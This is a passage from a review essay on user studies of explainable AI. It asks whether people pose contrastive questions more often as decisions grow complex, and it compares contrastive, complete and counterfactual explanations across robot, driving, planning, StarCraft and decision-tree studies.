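In the robot collection, people also raised alternatives outside the "why" category. In 63 questions about the robot's abilities, they asked whether it could do the same thing differently, for example faster. Together with the 54 "why" questions that name an alternative, that makes 117, or 6% of the total. This count is generous, because many of the people who asked about abilities may have wanted a faster robot, not an explanation.

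None of the main categories in the three studies is about what the system examined before deciding, or how thoroughly. The closest is the 5.4% of robot questions about how the robot decided something, such as which chore to do first. The answer to such a question would be a rule or a priority, and need not include how many options the robot considered. The lack of a category about search is weak evidence that people don't care about it, since nothing in the videos or animations suggested that the system had searched through alternatives. A dispatcher who knows that the planner stops after a few seconds has more reason to ask how thoroughly it searched.

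### People do not always know what to ask

In a second study, Molaei and colleagues tested whether answering people's questions helped them understand what had happened. They replaced the researcher with a language model, GPT-3, and showed 83 new participants clips of three near-crashes and three crashes. One group saw only the clips. A second group also read a written account of each clip, a third could ask questions, and a fourth could do both. Everyone then took a quiz about the clips.

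| What participants had | Median quiz score |
|---|---|
| Clips only | 56.7 |
| Clips and questions | 58.3 |
| Clips and a written account | 65.1 |
| Clips, a written account and questions | 65.1 |

The written account improved these scores, but being able to ask questions made no detectable difference, because participants didn't ask about most of what was on the quiz. About 95% of the answers they received about the clips were correct, so wrong answers don't explain the result. Of the 346 questions from the group without a written account, 42% were about the clip, and the rest were about self-driving cars in general.

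In the group that had read the account, only 29% of 366 questions were about the clip. Questions about the clip fell from about 145 to about 106, while general questions rose from about 201 to about 260. People who already knew the facts became more interested in how such cars work, though one might have expected them to ask why the car had not done something else. In the drilling project, users' questions shifted the other way. The comparison is rough, because Molaei and colleagues did not count contrastive questions here, and the passengers would never have to work with the car again.

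Part of the problem may be that good questions are hard to come up with. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people without training in planning often struggled to think of questions about plans. They used the explanation system less than its designers had intended and asked a narrow range of questions. The designers then added a component that suggests relevant questions at each step.

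Written questions record what people can put into words, which may be less than what they want to know. Suggestions would help people who struggle to ask, but they would have the same weakness as the fixed list, because the system would supply the foils. A study could avoid this by collecting people's own questions before showing them the suggestions. The difference between the two sets would show how many contrastive questions people wanted to ask but had not thought of.

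### Frequent questions were not the most important ones

Wachowiak and colleagues had participants rate how important it was for a robot to be able to answer each of their questions, from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important). After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and between scenarios, questions about potential issues had the highest average, 4.01. These include what the robot would do if it dropped something and how it makes sure it does a task correctly. Questions about how the robot knew something averaged about 3.95. "Why" questions came second to last at 3.58, just above questions about the robot's beliefs and feelings at 3.53.

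Questions about potential issues made up only 6.1% of the total, so a designer who built answers in order of frequency would get to the most important questions late. The gap between 4.01 and 3.58 is too large to be chance, but it is less than half a point on a five-point scale, and no category averaged below 3.5.

The low rating for "why" questions may also be largely due to the household setting. Someone who asks why the robot packed an orange rather than another fruit can manage without the answer. Only 26 of the 190 "why" questions were about a failure, such as bumping into the bed. People might well give higher ratings to "why" questions about a crash or a missed medical appointment. People also rated only their own questions, so the average for "why" questions comes only from those who asked them.

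### What people can see and what they already know

The mix of questions in the robot study depended heavily on whether people read a report of what the robot had done or watched a video of it. Questions about the details of its actions made up 36% of the total after a report, but only 16% after a video. Wachowiak and colleagues explain that the reports gave only an outline, while the videos already showed the details. The videos led to more questions about the robot's abilities and its beliefs or feelings.

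This kind of difference can look like an effect of complexity. Suppose 16% of the questions about an easy scenario are about details and 10% are contrastive. If the share about details rises to 36% in a hard scenario and the other kinds shrink in proportion, the contrastive share falls to 7.6%. It falls because the hard scenario left out more facts, although people are still as interested in alternatives. This could happen whenever a display has a fixed amount of space. For example, a screen that shows every stop for three vans may have room for only each van's next stop when there are ten.

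The driving study has an example of the same effect. The participants saw only the view through the windshield, so the person in the near-crash had to ask whether the vehicle behind had hit the car, which a real passenger would have felt.

Wachowiak and colleagues also found a difference between the 76 people who rated their experience with robots from 1 to 3 on a seven-point scale and the 24 who rated it from 4 to 7.

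| What the question is about | Less experienced | Difference for the more experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | 23.3% | −7.6 points |
| The state of the surroundings | 9.8% | −6.7 points |
| Potential issues | | +4.6 points |
| How the robot decided something | | +3.5 points |
| The robot's beliefs, feelings or opinions | | +3.1 points |
| What the robot is able to do | | +2.9 points |

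Experienced people asked fewer simple factual questions, as the familiarity explanation predicts. But the two decreases add up to 14.3 points and the four increases to 14.1 points, so the other six categories, including "why", gained only about 0.2 points together. The "why" share could have risen by more than that only if some of the other five had fallen. Experienced people seem to have asked more about potential problems and how the robot decides instead.

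These differences are only suggestive, because the researchers did not test them for statistical significance and the experienced group was small. Its members also knew robots in general but not the ones in the videos, and they saw each robot perform a given task only once. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that people may begin by asking about a robot's abilities and later ask why it has departed from its usual behavior. Someone who knows what the robot usually does already has a foil, so a study that followed robot owners for several months could find many more contrastive questions.

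### Whether harder scenarios brought more contrasts

None of the three studies set out to vary complexity, but the three animations in the plan study allow a rough comparison.

| Animation | What people could ask about | "Why" questions | All questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River crossing | Anything | 65 | 67 | 97% |
| Package delivery | Decisions and actions | 50 | 54 | 93% |
| Objects on a grid | Decisions and actions | 42 | 47 | 89% |

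The share of "why" questions falls slightly from one animation to the next. If the questions are independent, a gap at least as large as the one between the river crossing and the grid would occur by chance about one time in eight. People also saw the river crossing first, when they were fresh, and the total number of questions had fallen by 30% by the end. The share started at 97% and had almost no room to rise, so this study could hardly have found a shift toward "why" questions even if complexity does cause one.

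It is not clear which animation was hardest, because Krarup and colleagues did not measure difficulty. They chose all three problems because they were simple to understand. In the river problem, five people and a boat, each on one of two riverbanks, can be arranged in at most 2⁶ = 64 ways. In the delivery problem, if each of the six packages can be in any of four places, the packages alone can be arranged in 4⁶ = 4,096 ways. By that measure, the delivery problem is much more complex. But many people would probably find the river problem harder, because the restrictions on the boat affect every crossing, while packages can mostly travel without getting in each other's way. Whether the share of "why" questions rises or falls as problems get harder depends on which of these two measures of complexity is used.

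The share of questions that name an alternative would be more useful if reported separately for each animation. The published counts for FQ1 to FQ8 combine all three animations, so the separate shares can't be calculated from them.

The clearest difference in the driving study was in how many questions people asked. Molaei and colleagues observed that participants had few or no questions about the uneventful drives, and therefore left such drives out of the second study. This is better evidence that surprise prompts questions than that complexity does. In the researchers' example of an uneventful drive, a car on a wet road brakes hard behind another, waits for a gap in the next lane and changes lanes. In their example of a crash, a driver looks away, turns too sharply and runs over a curb. The uneventful drive involves more vehicles and decisions, but a passenger would have more to ask about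 the crash.

Researchers could use the robot collection for a proper test, because the data are public and each question is linked to the video or report that prompted it. They could have people rate the 22 scenarios for complexity without seeing the questions, then compare the simpler half with the more complex half. They would need to compare videos only with videos and reports only with reports, since the two prompted such different questions. The collection has just 54 "why" questions that name an alternative, or two or three per scenario, so the test could detect only a large effect. If the share of these questions doubled from 2% in the simpler half to 4% in the more complex half, the test would have roughly a 70% chance of detecting the difference, and somewhat less after accounting for people who asked several questions.

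## Questions people ask while working with a system

The people who wrote questions about plans, household robots and self-driving cars mostly didn't need the answers for anything. Someone who has to improve a plan, or find out what is wrong with a program, asks questions to decide what to do next. In one study, people revising a plan with a language model's help relied heavily on questions like "Can I add this too?" In another, people following a fast strategy game mostly asked what was going on. Contrastive questions did not dominate in either group, although both tasks were much more complex than choosing one of three vans.

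### Planning a family's afternoon

Fouilhé and colleagues studied plan revision in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*. In their task, Parent's Afternoon, a family wants to do more than it has time for. In a small version, the parent wants to take the children to a match (worth 3 points), cook dinner (2) and go shopping (1), but doesn't have time for both the match and dinner. The best plan is the match and shopping, for 4 points. The user chooses which goals the plan must meet, and the planner either finds a plan or reports that none exists. The user can then ask questions and try another selection.

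The explainer answers from a list of conflicts and a list of corrections. A *conflict* is a set of goals that no plan can meet together, though dropping any one would make the rest possible. A *correction* is a set of goals that the user could drop to make the task solvable, with none dropped needlessly. Every correction includes at least one goal from each conflict. Here the only conflict is between the match and dinner, so the two corrections are to drop the match or to drop dinner. If dinner also conflicted with shopping, the user could drop either dinner alone or both the match and shopping.

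The explainer handles six types of question, which the researchers collected by interviewing people at a manufacturing company who were going to use a planning system. Two types apply when no plan exists, for instance because the user insisted on all three goals. The other four apply when a plan exists but leaves something out.

| Situation | Type | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan exists | Why unsolvable | Why is this impossible? | The match and dinner conflict |
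| No plan exists | How to make it solvable | How can I make it possible? | Drop the match or dinner |
| The plan has the match and shopping | Why not | Why isn't dinner in the plan? | It conflicts with the match |
| The plan has the match and shopping | What if | What if I insist on dinner? | You lose the match |
| The plan has the match and shopping | Can | Can we cook dinner too? | No |
| The plan has the match and shopping | How | How can we cook dinner? | Give up the match |

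Eifler and Fouilhé (2025), who describe the software behind the study, call the answer to a "why not" question a contrastive explanation. But the software's explainer uses the same information to answer "why not", "what if" and "can" questions, and only phrases the answers differently. All three types are about an alternative that the user names. A researcher who counted only "why" questions as contrastive would include just one of the three, so the measured contrastive share would fall whenever people switched from "Why isn't dinner in the plan?" to "Can we cook dinner too?"

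The two wordings suit different purposes. A parent who can still change the plan mainly needs to know whether dinner will fit, while one who has to explain to a child why there is no dinner needs the reason. Similarly, dispatchers who can override the planner may ask more "can" questions than those who have to justify its choice to a passenger.

### Half as many questions, but more answers

For the main task, Fouilhé and colleagues used 19 activities with 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. They recruited 131 people through Prolific and gave them 15 minutes to find the selection worth the most points, with a bonus of up to £5 for a good score. The task was hard to solve by intuition. The best selection left out six activities, including the parent's drink with friends, which was worth 3 points, and no activity was worth more.

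One group chose questions from templates. The other used a chat interface, where a language model (GPT-4.1-mini) translated their questions for the explainer and put the answers into ordinary language. This group could type anything or click one of up to three suggested questions.

| | Templates | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 65 | 66 |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |
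| Standard deviation | 19.6 | 5.9 |
| Average score (maximum 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Participants who reached the maximum | 9 | 10 |
| Correlation between questions and score | −0.16 | 0.33 |

The language model group asked half as many questions but got more answers from the explainer, because one question can require several queries. If six activities are missing and someone asks "Can I add any other activity?", the system has to check all six. The average participant in this group made 41.7 queries, or nearly four per question.

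The mix of question types also depends on whether questions or queries are counted. Fouilhé and colleagues report that the language model group used "can" questions far more than any other type. Suppose someone asks three "why not" questions, each about one activity, and then asks whether any of the six missing activities would fit. Only one of the four questions is a "can" question, but it accounts for six of the nine queries. Counting queries would suggest that this person is mainly interested in what is possible, while counting questions would suggest that they are mainly interested in reasons.

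The researchers also suspect that their suggested questions raised the number of "can" questions, because the system often suggested asking about adding other activities and people often clicked on that suggestion. Of the 1,679 questions collected from this group, 61.7% came from the suggestions. (That total must cover more than the main task as counted in the table, since 66 people asking 11.4 questions each would have asked only about 750.) The mix therefore partly reflects what a language model suggested. The 640 or so questions that people typed themselves would be better evidence of what they wanted to know.

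In the language model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, and the number of questions accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. The template group showed no clear link. A difference this large between the two correlations would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. That probability rises to about 7% if the comparison uses ranks, which limit the influence of a few people who clicked on nearly everything.

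Asking questions may not have caused the better scores, because people who try harder probably ask more questions and also test more selections. Still, a weaker correlation (0.25) remained when the researchers divided each person's questions by the number of selections they had tried. A stronger test would limit how many questions randomly chosen participants could ask and check whether they scored lower. Unlike the overall correlation, it could also show which types of question help.

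These figures exclude participants who never used the explainer. Half of the recorded conversations ended after one question and one answer, though the average was 4.3 messages. Many people therefore stopped before the point at which the passenger in the driving study thought of an alternative. The longer conversations were not entirely spontaneous, because the language model had instructions to keep users talking and suggest follow-up questions.

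### What people typed without suggestions

*Conversational Goal-Conflict Explanations in Planning via Multi-Agent LLMs* appears to describe the pilot study that led the researchers to add suggestions. The pilot's 70 participants worked on an easier version with 15 goals and 35 conflicts. The 36 who had to type their questions asked an average of 2.5, while the 34 with templates asked an average of 10.5.

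Those who typed mainly asked why the task was unsolvable. They seem to have turned to the explainer when they were stuck and otherwise ignored it, although they could have asked about any activity missing from a working plan. Their comments suggest they didn't ask more partly because answers took about five seconds and sometimes more than ten, and because typing was an effort. They also needed to understand the system better to know what was worth asking, whereas the template group could read the list of questions.

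Expert users of the same tool made good use of the language model, so the difficulty may have been learning what it could do. People who typed and people who used templates also had similar results. The best selection was found by 22 of the 36 who typed and 23 of the 34 who used templates.

Across the two studies, people using the language model mostly asked "why" on the easier task and "can" on the harder one. Complexity may explain the difference, but the later study also added the suggestions and used a newer language model, and either could have changed what people asked.

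The template groups make a better comparison, because they had the same six types of question both times. Their average rose from 10.5 questions on the easier task to 22.8 on the harder one, even though the time limit fell from 20 minutes to 15. Harder tasks probably do prompt more questions, but part of the increase may reflect how long people kept working, since two thirds of the template group in the pilot found the best selection and had no reason to continue.

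Complexity can also change the mix by changing which questions are available. Users see the "why not" template only when a plan exists. Suppose someone tries ten selections, asks two questions after each, and picks at random from the available types. If eight selections are solvable, 16 of the 20 questions come from the four types offered when a plan exists, and about 4 of them (20% of the total) are "why not" questions. If the task is harder and only four selections are solvable, the figure falls to about 2 out of 20, or 10%, even though the person is just as interested in "why not" as before.

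### Watching a StarCraft match

Penney, Dodge and colleagues recorded what people asked as they tried to understand a StarCraft II player they believed was an AI (*Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, 2018). In this strategy game, two players gather resources, build bases and fight in real time. A professional may take several hundred actions a minute, so the game is far more complex than anything in the dispatch experiment.

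The participants were 20 students at Oregon State University who had played StarCraft for at least 10 hours. None studied computer science. They worked in pairs, so that they would talk to each other, and watched a recording of a 16-minute match that they could pause, rewind and explore. Their task was to write down the decisions that mattered most to the outcome. The supposed AI was a human professional, because the researchers could not find a program that played well enough.

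The researchers sorted every question participants asked aloud into Lim and Dey's types, plus a new type for questions about whether an action was good.

| Type | Example | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | "So he just killed a scout right?" | 148 | 73% |
| What could happen | "What's he gonna do in response?" | 16 | 8% |
| Why did | "What was the point of that?" | 14 | 7% |
| How to | Whether a player has to build a certain structure | 9 | 4% |
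| How good or bad | Whether an attack is worth losing four more units | 8 | 4% |
| Why didn't | "Why aren't they attacking the base?" | 7 | 3% |

Only 7 of the 202 questions ask why the player did not do something. Miller would also count every "why did" question as contrastive, which brings the contrastive share to 10%. The "what could happen" type includes questions about what a player could have done instead, so some of those may be contrastive too. Counting all of them would raise the share to only 18%.

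The figures depend heavily on a few people. Two pairs asked 140 of the questions, and one of those pairs asked 13 of the 21 "why" questions, including 5 of the 7 that began with "why didn't". The exact share of "why didn't" questions therefore means very little. Without that pair, "what" questions still dominate at 76% of the total, and "why" questions make up 7%.

Participants may also have held back some "why" questions because they were talking to each other. Penney and colleagues note that people may not ask a question if they don't expect their partner to know the answer. A partner can find out what a player is building by clicking on the right part of the screen, but can only guess why. Participants might have asked many more "why" questions if they had been talking to an explainer that could give reasons. However, professional commentators know the game well enough to explain a player's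 reasons, and about half of their explanations in two other matches were also about what was happening.

### Surprise and overload in the same match

About half of the "why" questions followed something unexpected, such as a large army sitting idle in a corner. This supports the argument that surprise leads to contrastive questions. But the researchers also counted nine "what" questions prompted by surprise, such as "I don't get it, is he expanding?" Surprise therefore led to roughly as many "what" questions as "why" questions. When a situation is confusing enough, people first have to work out what they are looking at.

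Participants also showed signs of overload. Early in the match, when there was little on the screen, four pairs stopped for an average of 90 seconds to study individual units and buildings. Later, when a player might have 50 units of the same kind, participants paid them much less attention. One complained that they couldn't keep track of everything.

People also missed decisions they considered important. The players built new bases eight times, and most pairs thought such expansions were key decisions, but only one pair noted all eight. Fighting drew most people's attention away. After the battles began, participants wrote down few scouting decisions, although both players kept scouting. People can't ask "Why build a base there rather than here?" about a base they haven't noticed. The dispatch experiment avoided this problem by marking the planner's choice with an arrow, which may be one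 reason its participants chose contrastive questions in the complex scenarios.

The StarCraft study fits poorly with the idea that complex situations generally lead people to ask contrastive questions. But it didn't include a simpler game for comparison, so it doesn't refute the narrower claim that the share of contrastive questions rises with complexity. The same students might have asked even fewer "why didn't" questions about checkers.

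The recordings could provide a rough test, since a match starts with a handful of units and ends with hundreds of objects in play. Penney and colleagues give the number of questions for each pair, but not for each stage of the match. If the share of "why didn't" questions rose from the first five minutes to the last five, it would give the claim some support. But with only seven such questions, the researchers would need many more pairs. They would also have to separate complexity from familiarity, since by the end everyone has been watching the same two players for some time.

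The study's age matters less than it would for a test of an AI system, because the study measured what people ask. Still, people now used to asking a language model questions might ask more than these students asked each other.

### Searching for examples instead of asking why

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a tool of the same name that helps people examine an agent, a program that acts in an environment. The user describes a situation, and the tool answers with matching video clips from a library of recordings. The agents in the studies had learned by trial and error to drive on a simulated highway or to play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river.

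In pilot studies, the researchers first let people describe in their own words the behavior they wanted to see. Many requests were too vague for a program to use. For example, "The Frog can jump longer" lacks a point of comparison, and "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log" doesn't include an amount of time. The researchers then taught people a simple template to fill in by typing. This produced clearer requests, but the researchers eventually replaced the text boxes with menus to prevent typing errors and reduce mental effort.

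In the final version of ASQ-IT, users choose how a clip should start, how it should end, and what should change or stay the same in between. For example, they can ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4, still behind a car. ASQ-IT translates these choices into formulas in a temporal logic similar to the dispatch explainer's, but for single recordings instead of branching futures. Users never see the formulas. One of the paper's examples mistakenly reverses the result, so that a car that leaves lane 1 satisfies "always in lane 1" and a car that stays there does not.

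The Frogger menus allow almost 11 billion different queries. None of them is a "why" question, but users can still investigate reasons. For example, the researchers noticed that their frog sometimes hopped backward for no obvious reason. A user who wonders why can ask for clips in which it hops backward even though the road ahead is clear, then for clips in which it never hops backward, and compare the two. The comparison is contrastive, but a record of the queries would contain only two requests for examples.

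Amitai and colleagues ran two studies. In the first, laypeople could understand and write queries with the menus. In the second, people with some knowledge of AI looked for faults in an agent, and did better with ASQ-IT than with a fixed selection of clips. They also formed and tested their own theories about the agent's behavior, and rejected some. This is good evidence that people benefit from choosing what to look at, but we can learn little from it about which questions they would have asked without the menus, because the researchers had built the menus around what earlier participants wanted to see.

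### Questions about the search

None of these records can show how often people want to know what a planner examined. The StarCraft player was a person, so there was no search to inspect. ASQ-IT treats the agent as a black box and shows only what it did in the recordings, so a user can't use it to find out which moves the frog considered and rejected.

Such questions would have had little point in the family planning study, because the researchers had calculated all 224 conflicts in advance. When the system reported that the parent could not fit in a trip to the hairdresser, further searching would not have changed the answer. A planner that uses MCTS can rarely give such a definite answer, so dispatchers have more reason to ask.

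### The same people on an easy task and a hard one

In the family planning study, all participants spent up to ten minutes on an introductory version with 8 goals and only 2 conflicts before starting the harder main task. They could question the explainer during both, so researchers could compare the questions each person asked in the two tasks.

The template group would be the best place to start. When a plan exists, each missing activity comes with the same four questions ("why not", "what if", "can" and "how"), so a harder task adds one of each for every extra activity that doesn't fit. A longer list therefore can't raise the share of "why not" questions, though it might have in the dispatch experiment. Leaving out the questions people asked when no plan existed would also remove the effect of unsolvable selections.

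Practice would still be a problem, because everyone did the easy task first. A new study could have half of the participants do the hard task first. It would also have to add factual questions, such as "When does Bob's tennis training start?" Participants in the original study could switch between "can" and "why not" questions, but they couldn't get answers about the details of the plan, because they saw only which activities it included and the language model didn't know the plan either. Their questions therefore can't show whether people move from factual questions to contrastive ones.

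## Which answers people prefer as decisions get harder

Many experiments have people compare ready-made answers about the same decision instead of asking their own questions. These experiments can't show what people ask, but they can test An and colleagues' explanation for the shift, that people find contrastive answers more useful as decisions get harder.

### How naming a foil shortens an answer

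In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) studied programs built on beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). A belief is a stored fact about the situation, a desire is a goal, and an intention is a plan the program has committed to. Programmers write the possible plans in advance as a tree, where each goal branches either into the steps it requires or into alternative ways of reaching it.

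In Winikoff's example, an agent's goal is to get coffee, which it can do in three places. Coffee from the kitchen is free but poor, and requires a staff card, the agent's own or a colleague's. Coffee from Ann's office is free and decent, but Ann has to be in. Coffee from the shop is good but expensive. Ann is out, and the agent gets its own card and goes to the kitchen.

If someone asks "Why did you get your own card?", the program lists every goal, fact and preference that led to that step:

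1. The goal was to get kitchen coffee.
2. The agent had its own card.
3. A staff card was available.
4. Ann was not in her office.
5. The agent ranks its own card above a colleague's.
6. The agent ranks kitchen coffee above shop coffee.

If the question is "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", the answer contains only the second and fifth reasons. The program finds the point in the tree where the fact and the foil diverge, and drops the reasons that apply equally to both. It also drops the conditions for earlier steps, because someone who asks about this step presumably did not object to the ones before it.

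How much shorter the answer gets depends on the foil, the alternative that the decision is compared with. Going to the shop and getting the card branch apart at the top of the tree, so Winikoff's rules keep all six reasons for "Why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?" One of them is that Ann was out, which has nothing to do with the shop. If the asker names no foil, the program combines the answers for every possible foil, which again gives all six reasons.

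To measure more generally how much shorter contrastive answers are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees of at least 20 nodes and computed the full and contrastive answers for every action and every possible foil. Once the full answer had more than about 10 reasons, the median length of the contrastive answer hardly increased. This supports the premise that contrastive answers stay short while full answers grow. But the results cover all possible foils, and real people may favor distant ones, for which the contrastive answer is not much shorter.

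### What 104 people preferred

Winikoff then tested the answers on people recruited through Prolific, and kept 104 of 161 responses after removing inattentive and inconsistent ones. The participants read about six decisions, three by a robot making pancakes and three by a search-and-rescue drone. At the end of the survey, they saw the full and contrastive answers about each decision side by side and chose between them.

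| Decision | Reasons in full answer | Reasons in contrastive answer | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | 5 | 1 | Contrastive |
| Robot mixes the ingredients by hand | 3 | 1 | Contrastive |
| Robot flips the pancake with a spatula | 4 | 1 | Full |
| Drone flies to a charging station | 4 | 1 | Full |
| Drone hands over supplies | 7 | 3 | No clear preference |
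| Drone flies to the depot for supplies | 7 | 2 | No clear preference |

Each of the four clear preferences would arise by chance less than 0.4% of the time, so people did care which answer they got. But their preferences showed no sign of depending on length. If a preference for the contrastive answer counts as 1, no clear preference as 0 and a preference for the full answer as −1, the correlation is exactly zero with both the length of the full answer and the number of reasons saved. Six decisions are too few to rule out a link, though.

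The preferences don't follow complexity either, at least if the number of reasons behind a decision is a fair measure of it. People showed no preference for contrastive answers on the last two decisions, which had the most reasons and so should have produced the strongest preference. The full answers to both decisions also mentioned a task of guiding a first responder, when the drone's task was to deliver supplies, and that mistake should have made the contrastive answers more appealing.

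A better predictor of which answer people prefer is whether the contrastive answer kept the reason a reader would want. For the pancake, the program's foil was tossing it in the air, so the answer included only that the robot had a spatula and left out that the first side was ready. Winikoff suggests that participants weren't thinking of tossing and so found the answer irrelevant.

The same explanation fits the charging station. The program's foil was charging the battery on the spot, and its answer was that the drone was not yet at the station, which left out that the battery was low. The answer did state its foil, but few readers would have wondered why a drone in mid-flight wasn't already charging. In contrast, the obvious reason for mixing by hand is the lack of a mixer, and the contrastive answer gave only that reason.

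Participants asked no questions and never said which alternative they had expected, so the study partly measured how well the alternatives the program used for comparison matched the ones they had in mind. If participants had named their own alternatives first, contrastive answers might have done better for the spatula and the charging station.

### The kind of detail matters more than the amount

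In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested more directly which details people want. Their system turns a logical proof, such as a proof that a boat was fishing illegally, into an explanation. Three rules can shorten the explanation. The first removes repetition and trivial logical steps, the second removes the general rules that connect the facts to the conclusion, and the third removes background knowledge.

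The researchers analyzed ratings from 111 people recruited online, who compared longer and shorter explanations of events at sea and in the weather. People mostly rated the longer ones higher for understanding, detail, satisfaction, completeness and trustworthiness. But adding trivial steps back in made no clear difference, and 65% of the people who saw that comparison said the longer version contained nothing new and helpful. People were also unimpressed by a heatwave explanation that pointed out that 35 degrees is more than 25.

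The connecting rules were more useful. One of the five defense experts who also took part noted that "illegal fishing activities" needn't involve any fish, so the conclusion made no sense without the definition. Similarly, the drone's position means little to a reader who doesn't know that its battery is low.

None of these explanations was contrastive, and the researchers did not compare easy events with hard ones. Their results still cast doubt on the argument that people will want contrastive answers in hard cases because those answers are shorter. People seem happy to read more if the extra details help them connect the facts. A contrastive answer that leaves out obvious details should therefore do well, unless it also leaves out those connections.

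### When preference and trust disagree

Before comparing answers side by side, Winikoff's participants saw the same six decisions in three groups of about 35 people. One group got contrastive answers, one got full answers, and one got none. The contrastive group trusted both systems more than the full-answer group did. Its median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with 3.0 and 3.17.

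People did not prefer the contrastive answer for any of the drone's three decisions, so their preferences did not match their trust. The mismatch was greater for the spatula and the charging station. People preferred the full answers for both, yet those who had seen only the full answers were less confident that the system had acted correctly than those who had seen no explanation.

Winikoff suspects that long or complicated answers can lower trust. Seeing the answers side by side may also have affected the results, since people may accept "because I have a spatula" on its own but can tell what is missing when the full answer is beside it. A dispatcher normally gets one answer at a time, so the separate groups are closer to real use than the side-by-side choices.

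Higher trust is good only if the system deserves it. The robot and the drone made no mistakes, but an answer that raises trust in a planner's bad decisions would be harmful.

The evidence that contrastive explanations improve understanding is weaker. Participants rated their own understanding, and the contrastive group's ratings were clearly higher for only one of the six decisions, mixing by hand. With six comparisons, at least one difference that large would occur by chance about one time in five. Winikoff cites an earlier driving study by Daniel Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations did not improve understanding but made people better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

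### The effort of keeping a foil in mind

Testing what people can do with an explanation avoids relying on their own ratings of it. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, ran such a test for policies, the rules that set an agent's action in every situation. In reinforcement learning, a program learns its policy by trial and error. The explanations described the whole policy of an agent in a maze, so they answered a global question, not a local one about a single move.

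The researchers presented each policy as a decision tree, a diagram of yes-or-no tests that lead to an action. In the complete version, every path ended in an action such as "up" or "left". In the contrastive version, some paths ended in "same as Alice". Alice was another player in the maze, and participants had memorized her rule. She moved up in the lower half and down in the upper half, and stayed put if something blocked her.

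Participants used the trees to predict the agent's next move. Small trees had 4 or 5 endings and large ones had 9 or 10. Of the 87 people recruited, 36 could not answer the practice questions in two tries, so the researchers excluded them and kept the other 51.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster predictions | Felt easier | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
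| Small | Small | No clear difference | Complete | 86% | 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete | Complete | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Small | No clear difference | No clear difference | 84% | 92% |
| Large | Large | Complete | No clear difference | 90% | 80% |

The contrastive tree was never clearly better, even at half the size. The differences in accuracy could all be due to chance, but about 50 answers per comparison are too few to reliably detect a real difference of ten points.

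Halfway through, 98% of participants recalled Alice's rule correctly, so forgetting it does not explain the delay. Narayanan and colleagues think the effort of keeping the rule in mind may have slowed people down. A shorter explanation can take just as long to use, because a reader who sees "same as Alice" has to work out what Alice would do, whereas "left" needs no further thought.

The effort of reading a contrastive answer should depend on the foil, the alternative the person asks about. A dispatcher who asks about the red van can still see it on the map, but one who proposes a different order for four pickups has to remember that order while reading the answer. Harder decisions could make contrastive answers more tiring if they lead people to ask about sequences, and less tiring than full answers if they only add vans.

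In one comparison, the complete tree had only a slight speed advantage over the contrastive one when both were small, but a clear advantage when both were large. The researchers expect contrastive explanations to do better against much larger complete ones, but they did not test trees that large because the trees had to fit on a screen.

The paper says people "prefer" complete explanations, but the study measured speed, difficulty and accuracy, not preference. Even these measures did not always agree. For small trees of equal size, people found the complete version easier but were not clearly faster with it.

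### Bad news and the reader's own case

The decisions so far affected a robot, a drone or an imaginary player. People may prefer different answers when a decision affects them. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 698 participants to each imagine receiving one of six decisions: a bank's refusal of a loan, a prediction that they would arrive late, a high or low risk of heart disease, or a good or bad movie recommendation. Each participant then ranked six explanations of that decision.

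A complete explanation listed every factor. Two contrastive explanations compared the participant either with someone who got the opposite result or with the participant's own earlier situation. A counterfactual explanation described what would have changed the result. The last two compared the participant with people who got the same result.

The complete explanation came first overall, and also led on understanding, usefulness, trust and sufficient detail. The individual decisions looked different:

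- For the refused loan, people liked the counterfactual explanation and the contrast with a successful applicant best.
- For the late arrival, a contrast with the usual trip did about as well as the complete explanation.
- For the high risk of heart disease, a contrast with a healthier person did about as well as the complete explanation.

People rated these three decisions as more serious and more urgent than the movie recommendations, so contrastive explanations seem to have become more popular when more was at stake. (Ahn and colleagues write in their discussion that contrastive explanations did worse in time-sensitive situations, which contradicts their own results.) But all three decisions were also bad news, which may explain the preference. Someone who has just been denied a loan wants to know what to change, and a comparison with a successful applicant helps with that.

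Stakes and complexity are different, and the study's closest measure of complexity is how much professional knowledge a decision seemed to require. Medical decisions scored highest on this measure. For these decisions, participants found the complete explanation more understandable, while the contrast with their own past tended to seem less detailed for the good diagnosis. These effects were small, but they suggest against a shift toward contrastive explanations as decisions get more complex.

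Participants' rankings of how well each explanation helped them understand the decision matched their preference rankings, but only because the same people made both. They found it harder to pick out the important information in the complete explanation, yet thought it helped them understand the decision most. The researchers did not check whether it improved their understanding.

Preferences also differed between people. In written comments, 13 participants disliked comparisons of any kind and another 14 disliked comparisons with other people. One objected that "everyone has different personal context". Contrastive answers in dispatch may be more welcome than this study suggests when they compare vans rather than people. But a passenger who asks why another passenger got the earlier trip might react more like the loan applicants.

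### Answers to unexpected predictions

Surprise may explain when people like contrastive explanations better than complexity does. In *Influence of context on users' views about explanations for decision-tree predictions* (Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues, 2023), 83 people played either the director of a childcare center or a sales representative of a telephone company. A program predicted whether the center would accept a child, or whether a customer would leave. Participants saw background figures and guessed the outcome before they learned the prediction.

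They then compared two explanations. The basic one listed the features that led to the prediction, while the contrastive one also covered what someone might have expected. In one case, the background figures showed that children with good childcare were more likely to go on the waiting list (54%) than to get priority (11%), but the program predicted priority for one such child. The contrastive explanation included this expectation, then added that children like this one nearly always got priority if their parents had demanding jobs and their own health was average.

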